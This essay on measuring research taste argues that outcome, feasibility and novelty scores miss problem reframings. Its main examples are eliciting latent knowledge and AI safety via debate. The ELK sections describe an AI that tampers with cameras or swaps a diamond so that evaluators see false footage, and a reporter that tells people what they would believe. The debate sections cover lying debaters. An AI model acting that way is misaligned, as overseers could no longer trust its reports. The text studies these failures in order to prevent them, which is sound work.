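# Problem reframing in alignment research, and whether scores for research taste can credit it

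## Research taste, the scores it is split into, and what it means to reframe a problem

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, including where no human can easily check the result. Like any field, it depends on people choosing well what to work on, and researchers call this judgment research taste. As AI systems do more of the research, several groups have begun to measure the systems' own taste. One proposal splits taste into skills that can each be scored: predicting which idea will work better, judging whether a project can be finished, and spotting what is new. Critics object that the most valuable choices in alignment changed the question being studied, which these scores miss. Their examples are eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows even where its human evaluators cannot see it,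 and debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. If the critics are right, an AI system could do well on every score and still be unable to reframe a problem in this way. One reply is that people can judge a new question by trying to solve the narrower problems it opens and seeing how far they get. Others think people give reframing too much credit, or that a judge could score it directly.

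### What researchers mean by taste

Research taste is the intuition and judgment that guide a researcher's open-ended decisions, above all which problems and approaches to pursue. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), uses the term broadly, for any open-ended decision that no method will settle. Choosing a problem is the most visible example, but he also includes deciding which odd results deserve a closer look and predicting which experiments will convince people. Nanda thinks taste is learned rather than innate, but that people learn it slowly because feedback is slow. Researchers can discover within hours or days that an experiment was badly designed, but may need months or years to discover that a problem was badly chosen.

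People who build tests of research taste narrow the concept to what they can measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but measures only the experimental part. The test fixes the problem, and a system that reaches a human expert's result with half the computing time has, by their definition, twice the expert's experimental taste. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also counts the choice of what to read as taste. It scores a model by how closely the model's research proposals, written from the literature up to 2025, match what the same research communities went on to do in 2026. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gives a model a research goal and the results so far, and has it choose between the next step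 the original researchers recommended and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. Trehan and Chopra decline to call the researchers' choice the right answer, and report only how often and how consistently a model chooses it.

### Why split it into parts

A research direction may take years to prove itself, which is too long to wait when evaluating a new model, but part of research taste can be scored now. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) explain in *TASTE* that evaluation is even harder in safety research. Work on the risks of misaligned AI often involves forecasting what future systems will do, and work on detecting deception depends on attributing beliefs and intentions to a model, which is hard to do accurately. Neither can be checked automatically. Baig and colleagues think automating safety research might become necessary if AI development outruns the ability to manage its dangers,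 and they want reliable measurements before that happens. They therefore focus on one part of taste, judging research proposals, and score it against the preferences of experienced researchers. They chose this part because a poor initial direction can waste a great deal of time and money. People still make the largest decisions about research direction. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, cites a risk assessment by the evaluation organization METR that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas.

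The other motive is training. A score that a computer can produce thousands of times can serve as a reward, the signal that determines which outputs a model learns to produce more often. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) based such a reward on citations in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, and trained a judge model to pick the paper with more citations. A second model then proposed research ideas in batches. The judge compared each idea with every other idea in its batch, and the idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won, so an idea that beat five of seven others would earn 5/7, or about 0.71. A score's blind spots matter more when it is used this way, because a model that learns from the score has no direct incentive to make a kind of contribution the score misses.

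### How each score works

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that evaluators look for in an idea before its experiments have results: novelty, feasibility and value (the expected importance of the contribution). Importance is the hardest of the three to check, and the outcome score instead measures something narrower and easier to check.

An **outcome score** is how often a judge, human or machine, correctly predicts which of two ideas will work better on a stated measure. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test of this ability from conference papers. They kept the empirical papers and filtered out those about "rethinking" or "understanding" a topic. They paired ideas only from the same paper, because different papers may differ in settings unrelated to the ideas.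 The ideas in each pair share a goal, made up of at least three benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical result), and the idea that wins on more of them is labelled "better". The judge reads descriptions of both ideas, without the results, and picks the one it expects to be better.

Suppose two methods for spotting false statements in a chatbot's answers are tested on five benchmarks. Method A catches 71, 64, 80, 58 and 69 percent of the false statements, and method B catches 68, 66, 75, 55 and 61 percent. A does better on four of the five, so it is labeled the winner. A judge that picks the labeled winner in 26 of 40 such pairs has an outcome score of 65 percent. Wen and colleagues show a model each pair twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and count a changed answer as an error. A judge that guessed at random each time would score about 25 percent under that rule.

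When two ideas are compared on several benchmarks, a single label for the majority winner hides any benchmark that the other idea won. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) therefore labels each benchmark separately and sorts the pairs by difficulty, using the gap between the two results. It also uses the label as a training reward. In Kanke's variant, an AI agent proposes its own small experiments and, before any are run, states the probability that a chosen statistic will pass a threshold. The agent does not compare its idea with a rival.

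A **feasibility** score measures how well a judge estimates whether someone can complete a project with given time, methods and resources. Many evaluations only collect the judge's rating. *FlowPIE* (2026) uses a ten-point scale and asks raters to imagine a typical computer science doctoral student with one to two months, ample paid access to commercial models and few GPUs. A 10 means the project would take a few days, and a 3 means its method is flawed or it needs more resources than any academic lab has.

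A rating of this kind is only an opinion until someone tries the project. In *HARPA*, Vasu, Jansen and colleagues (2025) gave proposals to CodeScientist, an AI agent that writes and runs experiments. They counted a run as successful if the agent carried out the experiment faithfully, even when the result refuted the hypothesis, so an idea could be feasible but wrong. Human experts had rated one system's proposals more feasible than another's, and those proposals also led to more successful runs, 20 of 40 against 11 of 40. The researchers then used the records of these runs to train a scorer to predict which of two proposals would fare better. The scorer is also given the agent's computing budget, the data it can access, and whether it may involve people. A proposal that needs human participants ranks low for CodeScientist but might rank higher for a more capable agent.

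Suppose a judge gives three projects a 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 chance of finishing within two months. The first finishes and the other two do not. A common grade for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and result, where a finished project counts as 1 and an unfinished one as 0. Here it is (0.1² + 0.6² + 0.2²) / 3, or about 0.14. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and one who always forecasts 0.5 gets 0.25.

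A novelty score rates how far an idea departs from earlier work. Experts can provide the ratings. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, took reviewers' novelty ratings from two years of a large machine learning conference, dropped papers whose ratings differed by more than one point, and sorted the average ratings of the rest into five levels. The lowest level is for ideas that already exist in full, and the highest is for ideas that may open new research directions. A cheaper way is to ask a language model to rate one idea at a time or to pick the newer of two. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, warn that a small change in the instructions can reverse the model's choice on more than half of the same pairs.

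The remaining way to score novelty is to compute an idea's distance from earlier work. *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) describes software that turns each text into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a database of about 28 million earlier papers to compare a new idea with. *LigBench* (2026) combines two of these methods, with a weight of 0.7 on distance from related papers and 0.3 on a language model's rating. If an idea is close to known work and scores 0.4 for distance on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model rates its novelty at 0.9, the combined score is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55, a middling score that neither method gave.

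### Frames and reframings

Scoring outcomes requires a goal and scoring feasibility requires a project, so someone must first decide what the work is for. This decision, called a frame, has four parts: the question asked, what counts as success, what a researcher may observe or use, and what the researcher assumes about the system under study. A reframing changes at least one part, so that different work counts as progress on the same underlying concern.

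The Königsberg bridge puzzle is an example of reframing. In the eighteenth century, seven bridges joined the city's four pieces of land, and the puzzle was to find a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once. In 1736 the mathematician Leonhard Euler kept the concern but changed all four parts of the frame.

| Part of the frame | The walker's version | Euler's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Which walk crosses every bridge once? | For which layouts of land and bridges does such a walk exist? |
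| Success | A route | A rule that decides the matter for any layout |
| What one may use | The map and trial walks | The number of bridges at each piece of land |
| Assumption | There is a route to find | There may be none |

The new question is easy to answer. Someone who passes through a piece of land uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave, so only the places where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. Königsberg's four pieces of land have 5, 3, 3 and 3 bridges. All four numbers are odd, so no such walk exists. A walker would see this as a failure, but in Euler's frame it is a result.

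Reframing a problem differs from choosing, solving or restating one. Someone who decides to work on the Königsberg bridges rather than the shortest round for the city's postman is choosing between problems that have already been posed. Trying all 5,040 orders in which the seven bridges can be crossed is solving, and so is applying Euler's rule to another town, because by then the frame is given. Drawing the land as dots and the bridges as lines, then asking for a way to trace the figure without lifting the pen or repeating a line, is restating. A traced route succeeds exactly when the walked route would, so the frame is unchanged. I think any mathematician would admit that restating is harder to separate from reframing than the other two are, since a good drawing may be what makes somebody notice that only the number of bridges at each piece of land matters.

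Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) formalize much the same idea in *Discovery Foundation Models*. They write an ordinary task as (P, R, G, T, V), which stands for the problem, its representation, the objective, the available tools and the evaluator that checks the answer. Assumptions about the system are mostly in the representation, because no answer can mention a variable that the representation leaves out. They argue that most training and evaluation rewards competence only after someone has fixed this structure, and that some failures lie in the structure itself. For example, if two explanations predict the same value for everything a researcher measures, more hypotheses will not separate them, and the researcher needs a different measurement. In the psychology of creativity, *Problem Redefinition* (2021), an entry in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of the Possible, makes a related distinction by treating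 redefining a problem as a separate process from defining it.

### Simon's well-structured and ill-structured problems

Much of this goes back to Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, whose *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) listed six marks of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite test for any proposed solution, with a mechanical way to apply it. The next three require that the solver can represent the possible states, the moves between them and all relevant knowledge in some "problem space". The fifth is that this representation accurately matches the outside world, and the sixth is that all of this takes a practicable amount of computation. Proving a theorem in formal logic comes close to meeting these conditions, but designing a house does not, because the architect starts with no definite test of a good design and no complete list of materials, shapes or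 ways to begin.

Simon distinguished well-structured from ill-structured problems largely to argue that there is no real boundary between them. Chess looks well structured over a single move, but over a whole game the player keeps redefining the problem as the opponent replies. Simon held that problems become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. He also observed that a problem that is hopeless in one problem space may be easy in another, which fairly describes what happened with the bridges.

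*What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) argues that breakthroughs come from problem finding, and rarely from solving well-structured problems faster. Problem finding, it says, is often ill structured, and experienced researchers report that AI often falls short at it. Simon's account partly supports this. He granted that much effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. But he rejected the stronger claim that the real work is over once a problem has a structure, because then a person who faced a series of tasks from the same setting would find only the first one a problem. He also saw no reason to think that AI systems would need unknown kinds of process to handle ill-structured problems, so his account gives no ground for placing reframing beyond the reach of machines. It does suggest that reframing is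 hard to score, since an ill-structured problem may lack the first item on his list, a definite test for a proposed solution.

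## How eliciting latent knowledge and debate changed the question

Alignment researchers lose the first item on Simon's list, a definite test for a proposed solution, once AI systems do things that people cannot follow. The usual test is to have a person rate what a system has done or plans to do. Such ratings are a useful training signal only while the person can tell good behavior from bad. "AI safety via debate" (2018) and "Eliciting latent knowledge" (2021) express doubt that finding better raters or showing them more would be enough, and they change the question.

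### ELK: from good-looking plans to honest reports

*My research methodology*, a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that predates the ELK report, describes the older frame. Developers train a model to predict what a set of cameras will show if an AI system takes a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for plans whose videos would rate highly. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to understand the plans, so the system can find ones that no person would have thought of. But the highest-rated video may come from a plan to take over the cameras and show the raters false footage.

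Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine such a system guarding a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. The machinery can stop very sophisticated robberies, but only in combinations too complicated for a person to work out, so the AI runs it while a person watches the room through a camera. The AI's search might settle on a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. Either way, the person sees a diamond on its pedestal and approves.

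More cameras would catch the simpler tricks, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, partly because a capable enough system might fool every camera at once. They also thought it dangerous for the owners to need to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

They started instead from what the predictor, the model that forecasts the video, must already contain. If it can forecast what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, something in its computation must keep track of the tampering. The raters lack this information, but the model has it. If they could ask the model whether the diamond is still there and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked. All four parts of the frame change:

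| Part of the frame | Before ELK | ELK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Which plans lead to futures that look good to evaluators? | How can developers train a model to report what it knows? |
| Success | Evaluators rate the predicted video highly | The model never gives an answer that it clearly knows is worse than another |
| What one may use | Predicted videos, planned actions and human ratings | All of these, and the model's internal computation |
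| Assumption | Whatever matters will be visible to a careful evaluator | The model has the missing facts, perhaps in concepts that people do not share |

Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of what it means for a model to know something, and did not expect one before someone solved the problem. They kept to cases that leave little room for argument and set aside borderline ones, such as whether a chair is the same chair after someone has replaced it piece by piece. Suppose a model predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond because a convincing fake will replace the real one. If it can also predict how people use the words "diamond" and "in the room", then it knows the diamond has gone, and "yes, it is still there" is plainly false.

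### Two reporters that the training data cannot separate

To question the predictor, developers would attach a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's computation and answers in ordinary language. The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases. Developers could let a weak AI system run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough to notice, and have people label what happened. They would then hope that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

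Christiano and colleagues showed how this might fail by imagining a simple predictor that uses a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each value of a variable given its causes. The predictor fills in what it has observed and what the system will do, then works out the probable values of everything else, including the rest of the video. The people who label the data also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs has different variables.

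One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the values that the predictor has computed into human terms. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of places such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports which of those places contains it.

Another possibility is the human simulator. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The two reporters behave like this when someone asks whether the diamond is in the vault:

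| Situation | Used in training? | A person would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in view of the camera | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft behind an obviously fake picture | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft so well that nobody could notice | No | Yes | No | Yes |

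Training adjusts a reporter to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the labels. The two reporters give the same answers in every situation that people can label correctly, so their losses there are identical and training does not favor the honest one. They would answer differently in the fourth situation, but developers cannot use it because a person would label it wrongly. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, which reproduces them and so has the lower loss. Asking the reporter whether it is honest does not help either. As *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates, a model that gives whichever answer the questioner is most likely to believe will say yes.

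Even if the argument is right, training might well produce the translator instead of the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already represents what is happening in the scene, but they argued that nobody had a reason to count on it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later turned this into a theorem about training that relies only on feedback on a model's behavior.

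### The builder and the breaker

An honest reporter and a dishonest one can perform equally well in training, so training performance cannot be the test of a solution. Christiano and colleagues instead tested proposals with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works and how people label the data. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that would do just as well in training. The builder can then object that the situation is incoherent or that training would not produce the bad reporter. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

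The breaker's situation only has to be possible, not likely. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they feared that a method that works on systems of human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They also argued that the game is fast, since researchers can reject many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

In one round the builder tries to get labels for harder cases. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and the observer checks only three, none of which is the one the operator exploits. A reporter that simulates the observer will get the answer wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts and checks all hundred flaws. It matches the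 operator's labels and fails only when a plan depends on something no person understands, such as an obscure effect in transistors that corrupts a computer's memory.

The builder next proposes using AI assistants to extend what people understand. Debate and amplification are two proposed ways to train such assistants. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and AI systems answer those. Christiano and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that these methods work perfectly, but the breaker can still object. The predictor learned by gradient descent, a long series of small automatic adjustments that improve its predictions, and nothing guarantees that people can acquire the same knowledge about as efficiently through explanation and experiment. Assistants that could teach people everything the predictor knows might take far more computing power to train than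 the predictor did. The rules exclude that, because a solution can use only a little more computing power than the unsafe system it replaces.

Other rounds leave the labels alone and penalize features expected of a bad reporter. With a large enough predictor, a penalty on complexity favors the simulator instead of the translator it was supposed to favor, because the translator's dictionary grows with the predictor and eventually becomes more complex than the simulator's model of a person. A penalty on computing time did better. The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, and Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever set of training examples that would make this advantage decisive.

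The hard cases in these rounds are mostly problems of **ontology identification**. An ontology here is the set of things and properties that a person or model uses to represent the world. If people represent the world as solid objects and the predictor represents it as atoms, someone has to find out which arrangements of atoms are diamonds. Christiano and colleagues doubted that real mismatches would be this tidy, and worried more about internal concepts that correspond to nothing people have a name for. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50 percent of the remaining difficulty of ELK or 5 percent. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

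The ELK report does not claim to have invented the question. It credits researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, with a much earlier interest in ontology identification, and it lists several other close relatives of ELK. In announcing the report, Christiano's organization, the Alignment Research Center, described its main contribution as a range of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems hard and important. *My research methodology* shows that the question changed in steps. Christiano began with human ratings, then tried ratings with AI help, and then searched for models that people could understand. He moved on from each idea because he had thought of a way it could fail. Crediting the ELK report with a reframing therefore requires saying how much of it was already in place by 2021. The report's clearest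 additions were a strict test for solutions and a small, concrete setting in which to apply it.

### Debate: from judging an answer to judging an argument

Three years earlier, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had started from the same weakness in human ratings. It ranked tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. If a person can do the task, an AI system can learn it by imitation. If a person can only recognize when it is done well, as with a backflip by an oddly built robot, the system can learn from the person's ratings. For harder tasks still, even a full explanation may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find.

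A second AI system could point out the flaw. But the person may be unable to tell whether the flaw is real, so the first system should be able to answer the criticism, and the second to answer the answer. Carried to its limit, this becomes a debate. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's announcement of the work, describes the step in just these terms: "we reframe the learning problem as a game". The game runs as follows:

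1. Both AI agents see a question.
2. Each agent gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

Once training is over, users can stop at the second step and take the answer. The debate is meant to make honest answers win, and the proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, an agent that opens with a falsehood gives its opponent an easy win. Irving and colleagues presented the claim as an empirical one that might hold in some settings and fail in others.

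"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, and the judge is inclined to agree. Alice points out that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence does not show when to stop, because the judge felt sure about Bali before hearing about the passport.

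Alice, who proposed Alaska, may not switch to Hawaii halfway through the debate, because switching would concede Bob's point that somewhere beats Alaska. This rule keeps debates short. A full case for one destination would compare it with every other and answer every objection. Those arguments form a tree with many branches, and a debate follows only the branch that the two agents chose to fight over. If both agents are strong debaters, the result on that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate the moves of two Go professionals can watch one game and make a fair guess at who is better.

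### What a weak judge can reach in theory

Irving and colleagues made the idea more precise with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proof that the answer is yes in polynomial time, even if finding the proof might take far longer. For example, it may be very hard to find out whether any route through 200 towns is shorter than 5,000 kilometers, but anyone given such a route can check it by adding up the distances.

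Now replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time and gives a verdict of yes or no. If H answers a question q by itself, it can handle only problems in P. If an AI agent supplies an answer or a proof x for H to check, the method reaches NP. In symbols, the answer to q is yes when

∃x H(q, x),

which means that there is some x that H accepts. This corresponds to training on human ratings. A debate with one statement from each side gives

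∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

Here Alice has a statement x for which H rules in her favor whatever reply y Bob makes. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all". Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger. PSPACE also includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

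Counting primes shows how a weak judge can manage this. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob makes her divide her total between the two halves of the range, and she claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Her numbers must add up to seven, so at least one of them is false, and Bob picks the upper half. She now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob picks the second group, which she divides into one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob picks the last pair, and Alice has to name a number, so she says 15. The judge, who has only had to add small numbers until now, checks that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses. Each challenge halves the range, so even a claim about all the primes below a billion would be reduced to one number after about thirty challenges. If Alice had said six at the start, Bob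 would have had no winning move.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called it only an analogy, and used it to argue that a weak judge doesn't necessarily limit how much a strong system can learn. The theorem also leaves out how the agents would learn to play. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy may exist but never be found by training.

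### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used images. As the judge, they trained a neural network to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, using only a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. It named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 percent with four.

Two debaters could see the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing a pixel to the judge until it had seen four or six in all. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The debaters were search programs, not trained networks, and each tried 10,000 continuations per move.

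In the main version, the liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel was revealed. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. In a harder version, the liar did not name a digit in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over games where the honest debater moved first and games where the liar did.

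| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names its digit first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge improved because an honest debater can choose pixels to fit the particular lie it faces. To refute the claim that a 5 is a 6, for instance, it can reveal pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none. Having only two digits to choose from rather than ten doesn't explain the gain, because the rule about the nine lies requires the true digit to win all nine games. If the judge saw the same pixels in every game, the true digit would have to beat all nine rivals at once, exactly as in the test without debate. Making the liar commit in advance helps for the same reason, and with four pixels it adds more than 25 percentage points to the judge's accuracy.

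The experiment supports the central claim, but under favorable conditions. The judge was a fixed program with no biases to exploit, and all the evidence it received was genuine. The debaters could see more than the judge, but the method is meant for systems that can also reason better. The researchers also tried a version among themselves in which people argued in words over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each side could reveal only one pixel per game. They found it extremely difficult to lie, but they ran no formal study.

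### The problem that debate brought with it

Debate changed the question from whether a person can judge an answer to whether a person can judge an argument about it. The judge can also use an opponent's objections, in addition to the answer and its explanation. Researchers therefore assume that a matched opponent can expose a bad answer, rather than that people can spot one themselves. Success now means that honesty is the best strategy in the game, rather than that the person approves of the answer, and researchers can test this by counting how often honest debaters win.

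The complexity argument doesn't show that people are good enough judges. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by what one already believes rather than by whether its logic is valid. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. The researchers also imagined a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters might narrow it to one small inference, and the judge might be able to check its logic without knowing what half the words mean, but the researchers said they expected readers to feel uneasy about that. Another difficulty is that many sound judgments rest on a lot of weak evidence taken together, while a debate follows a single line of argument.

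Later researchers have taken up these questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares people and weaker models as judges. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) addresses obfuscated arguments, which are dishonest arguments that one debater can easily produce and the other cannot efficiently refute.

### A problem and a method

Both changes serve the same concern and accept that the human supervisor will never see everything that matters. People still supply the labels or the verdicts, but the missing information has to come from an AI system, either from inside the predictor in ELK or from an opponent with an incentive to reveal it in debate. Both ideas built on earlier work. Irving and colleagues found debate while trying to understand amplification better, and noticed that the two correspond to equivalent definitions of PSPACE, debate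 to one in terms of games and amplification to one in terms of a problem that splits repeatedly into smaller ones.

ELK and debate gave other researchers different work to do next. The ELK report states a problem and rejects, for the worst case, every solution it considers. Progress means finding either a strategy that no breaker can defeat or a situation that defeats every strategy, which would suggest that the task is impossible. Debate is a procedure that people can run, so they can study its open problem, whether honest players win in front of real judges, by experiment. A 70 percent win rate for honesty would be an encouraging start for debate, but a reporter that told the truth 70 percent of the time would not solve ELK, because a solution has to hold in the worst case.

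Debate and ELK also differ in what information a training method can use. In the basic form of debate, the judge sees only the agents' statements. Irving and colleagues suggested also letting each debater read the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to prove to the judge. Christiano and colleagues thought ELK could hardly work without such information, because reporters that give the same answers may differ only in how they compute them.

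Christiano worked on both debate and eliciting latent knowledge, and by 2021 he thought that debate's most severe difficulties would remain even if it worked as intended. The complexity analogy deals with a system that can compute more than its judge. Lechner and colleagues think that an AI system's real advantage is more likely to come from facts it has learned and people have not, as in the SmartVault. The debaters in the digit experiment also knew things the judge didn't, but they could settle any dispute about a pixel by revealing it. In the SmartVault, the camera image itself is in doubt, and the debaters may have nothing more basic to show the judge.

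## The case that outcome, feasibility and novelty scores cannot credit a reframing

Critics of subskill scores, which rate parts of research taste separately, think these scores would fail to credit most good reframings. Similarly, a person who judged plans for the SmartVault only by how they looked on camera would have seen no value in ELK, because asking a model what it knows does not make any plan look better. No published source sets out the whole argument, but several state parts of it.

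In its strongest form, the argument assumes a perfect judge. Outcome and feasibility scores grade how well somebody predicts, so if the only complaint were bad predictions, better training might fix it. Suppose instead that a judge always knows which of two ideas will win on a stated measure, how likely a project is to finish, and how far an idea is from everything written before. To credit reframings, this judge's three ratings would have to put a good new frame above a bad one that is otherwise similar. The argument that they would not runs as follows:

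1. Some of the most valuable choices in alignment research were reframings, such as ELK and debate.
2. Nobody can label one idea the winner unless both ideas compete on the same measure.
3. A reframing changes what counts as success, so when someone first proposes it, the old frame and the new one share no measure that is fair to both.
4. A feasibility estimate takes a goal as given and concerns only the chance of reaching it.
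5. A novelty score rises with distance from earlier work, whether or not the new question is better.
6. A new frame is better than the old one if work inside it does more for the original concern, and none of the three ratings depends on that.
7. Therefore a judge could get all three ratings exactly right and still be unable to tell a good reframing from a bad one.

The opening claim about ELK and debate has only partial support in print. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an online essay, describes a related worry that alignment may depend more on conceptual breakthroughs than capabilities research (work on making AI more powerful) does, and that such breakthroughs may be harder to get from an AI system than routine science. But the essay argues that safety research is not drastically different from other research. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, expects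 "reconceptualizations" to matter on the way to safe superintelligence and thinks that some earlier ones were important. Neither source ranks reframings above every other contribution, and no published source shows that they belong there. The argument doesn't need that ranking, because a test that could not register reframings would have a serious gap even if they mattered only as much as good experiments.

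Premises 2, 4 and 5 follow from how people build the tests, and premise 3 has a published defense. Premise 6 has no published source, although most of the argument depends on it.

### An outcome label depends on a goal

Each item in Mule and colleagues' test has a research goal, two ideas, and a label marking which idea does better on that goal. They skipped 327 of the 1,918 leaderboards they had collected because those leaderboards had no usable description of the goal, and without a goal a judge has nothing to predict.

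A reframing involves an old goal and a new one. One method may do better on the old goal and another on the new one. A perfect judge can predict both results, but neither result shows which goal to adopt. Wen and colleagues define a research goal as a set of benchmarks, so changing the goal only creates a different item in their test. They reasonably filtered out papers about "rethinking" a topic, because many of these have no two methods to compare, but the filter probably also removed the papers most likely to contain a reframing.

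Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the problem is worse for alignment. For most of its history, they write, AI research asked whether machines can behave intelligently, and the right answers didn't depend on who did the grading. Researchers now also ask whether machines can do this while remaining aligned, interpretable and safe, and people have to deliberate to settle the criteria for that. They think nobody has yet shown that benchmark gains track real progress on the newer question.

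Lotfi and colleagues' most precise example is the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The paper did not claim that its images were better than those of existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference. It became one of the most cited works in machine learning. But the conference accepted it, so people recognized some of its value without a benchmark win. Lotfi and colleagues also discuss neural machine translation, which for years could not compete with statistical translation and then overtook it. That case is further from a reframing, because the goal was always good translation. The method needed time to mature, and it would eventually have earned a high outcome score.

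Debate fits premise 3 less well than ELK does. The experiment with handwritten digits compared judging with and without debate on one fair measure, the judge's accuracy, and a perfect outcome judge in 2018 would have picked debate. But the comparison was possible only because Irving and colleagues had already thought of debate and designed a game to test it. The experiment also did not show whether the debate frame suits people who must judge questions they cannot check, which was the reason for proposing debate.

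### What feasibility and novelty leave open

Kanke's study shows how little feasibility can reveal about whether a project is worth doing. AI agents proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers, and other agents, given at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor for each, delivered 412. A perfect judge of feasibility would have approved almost all of them, which would not have helped anyone choose between them. AI judges considered only 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new.

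An experiment could also easily count as new. Two models searched the literature and labeled each experiment as equivalent to existing work, a close variant, or distinct. The starting papers were at most about two months old, so an experiment mostly counted as new because nobody had published it yet. Most of the experiments on models' lists of obvious follow-ups counted as new too. The AI reviewers thought only 73 of the 194 experiments went beyond the starting paper in a way that few researchers would think of.

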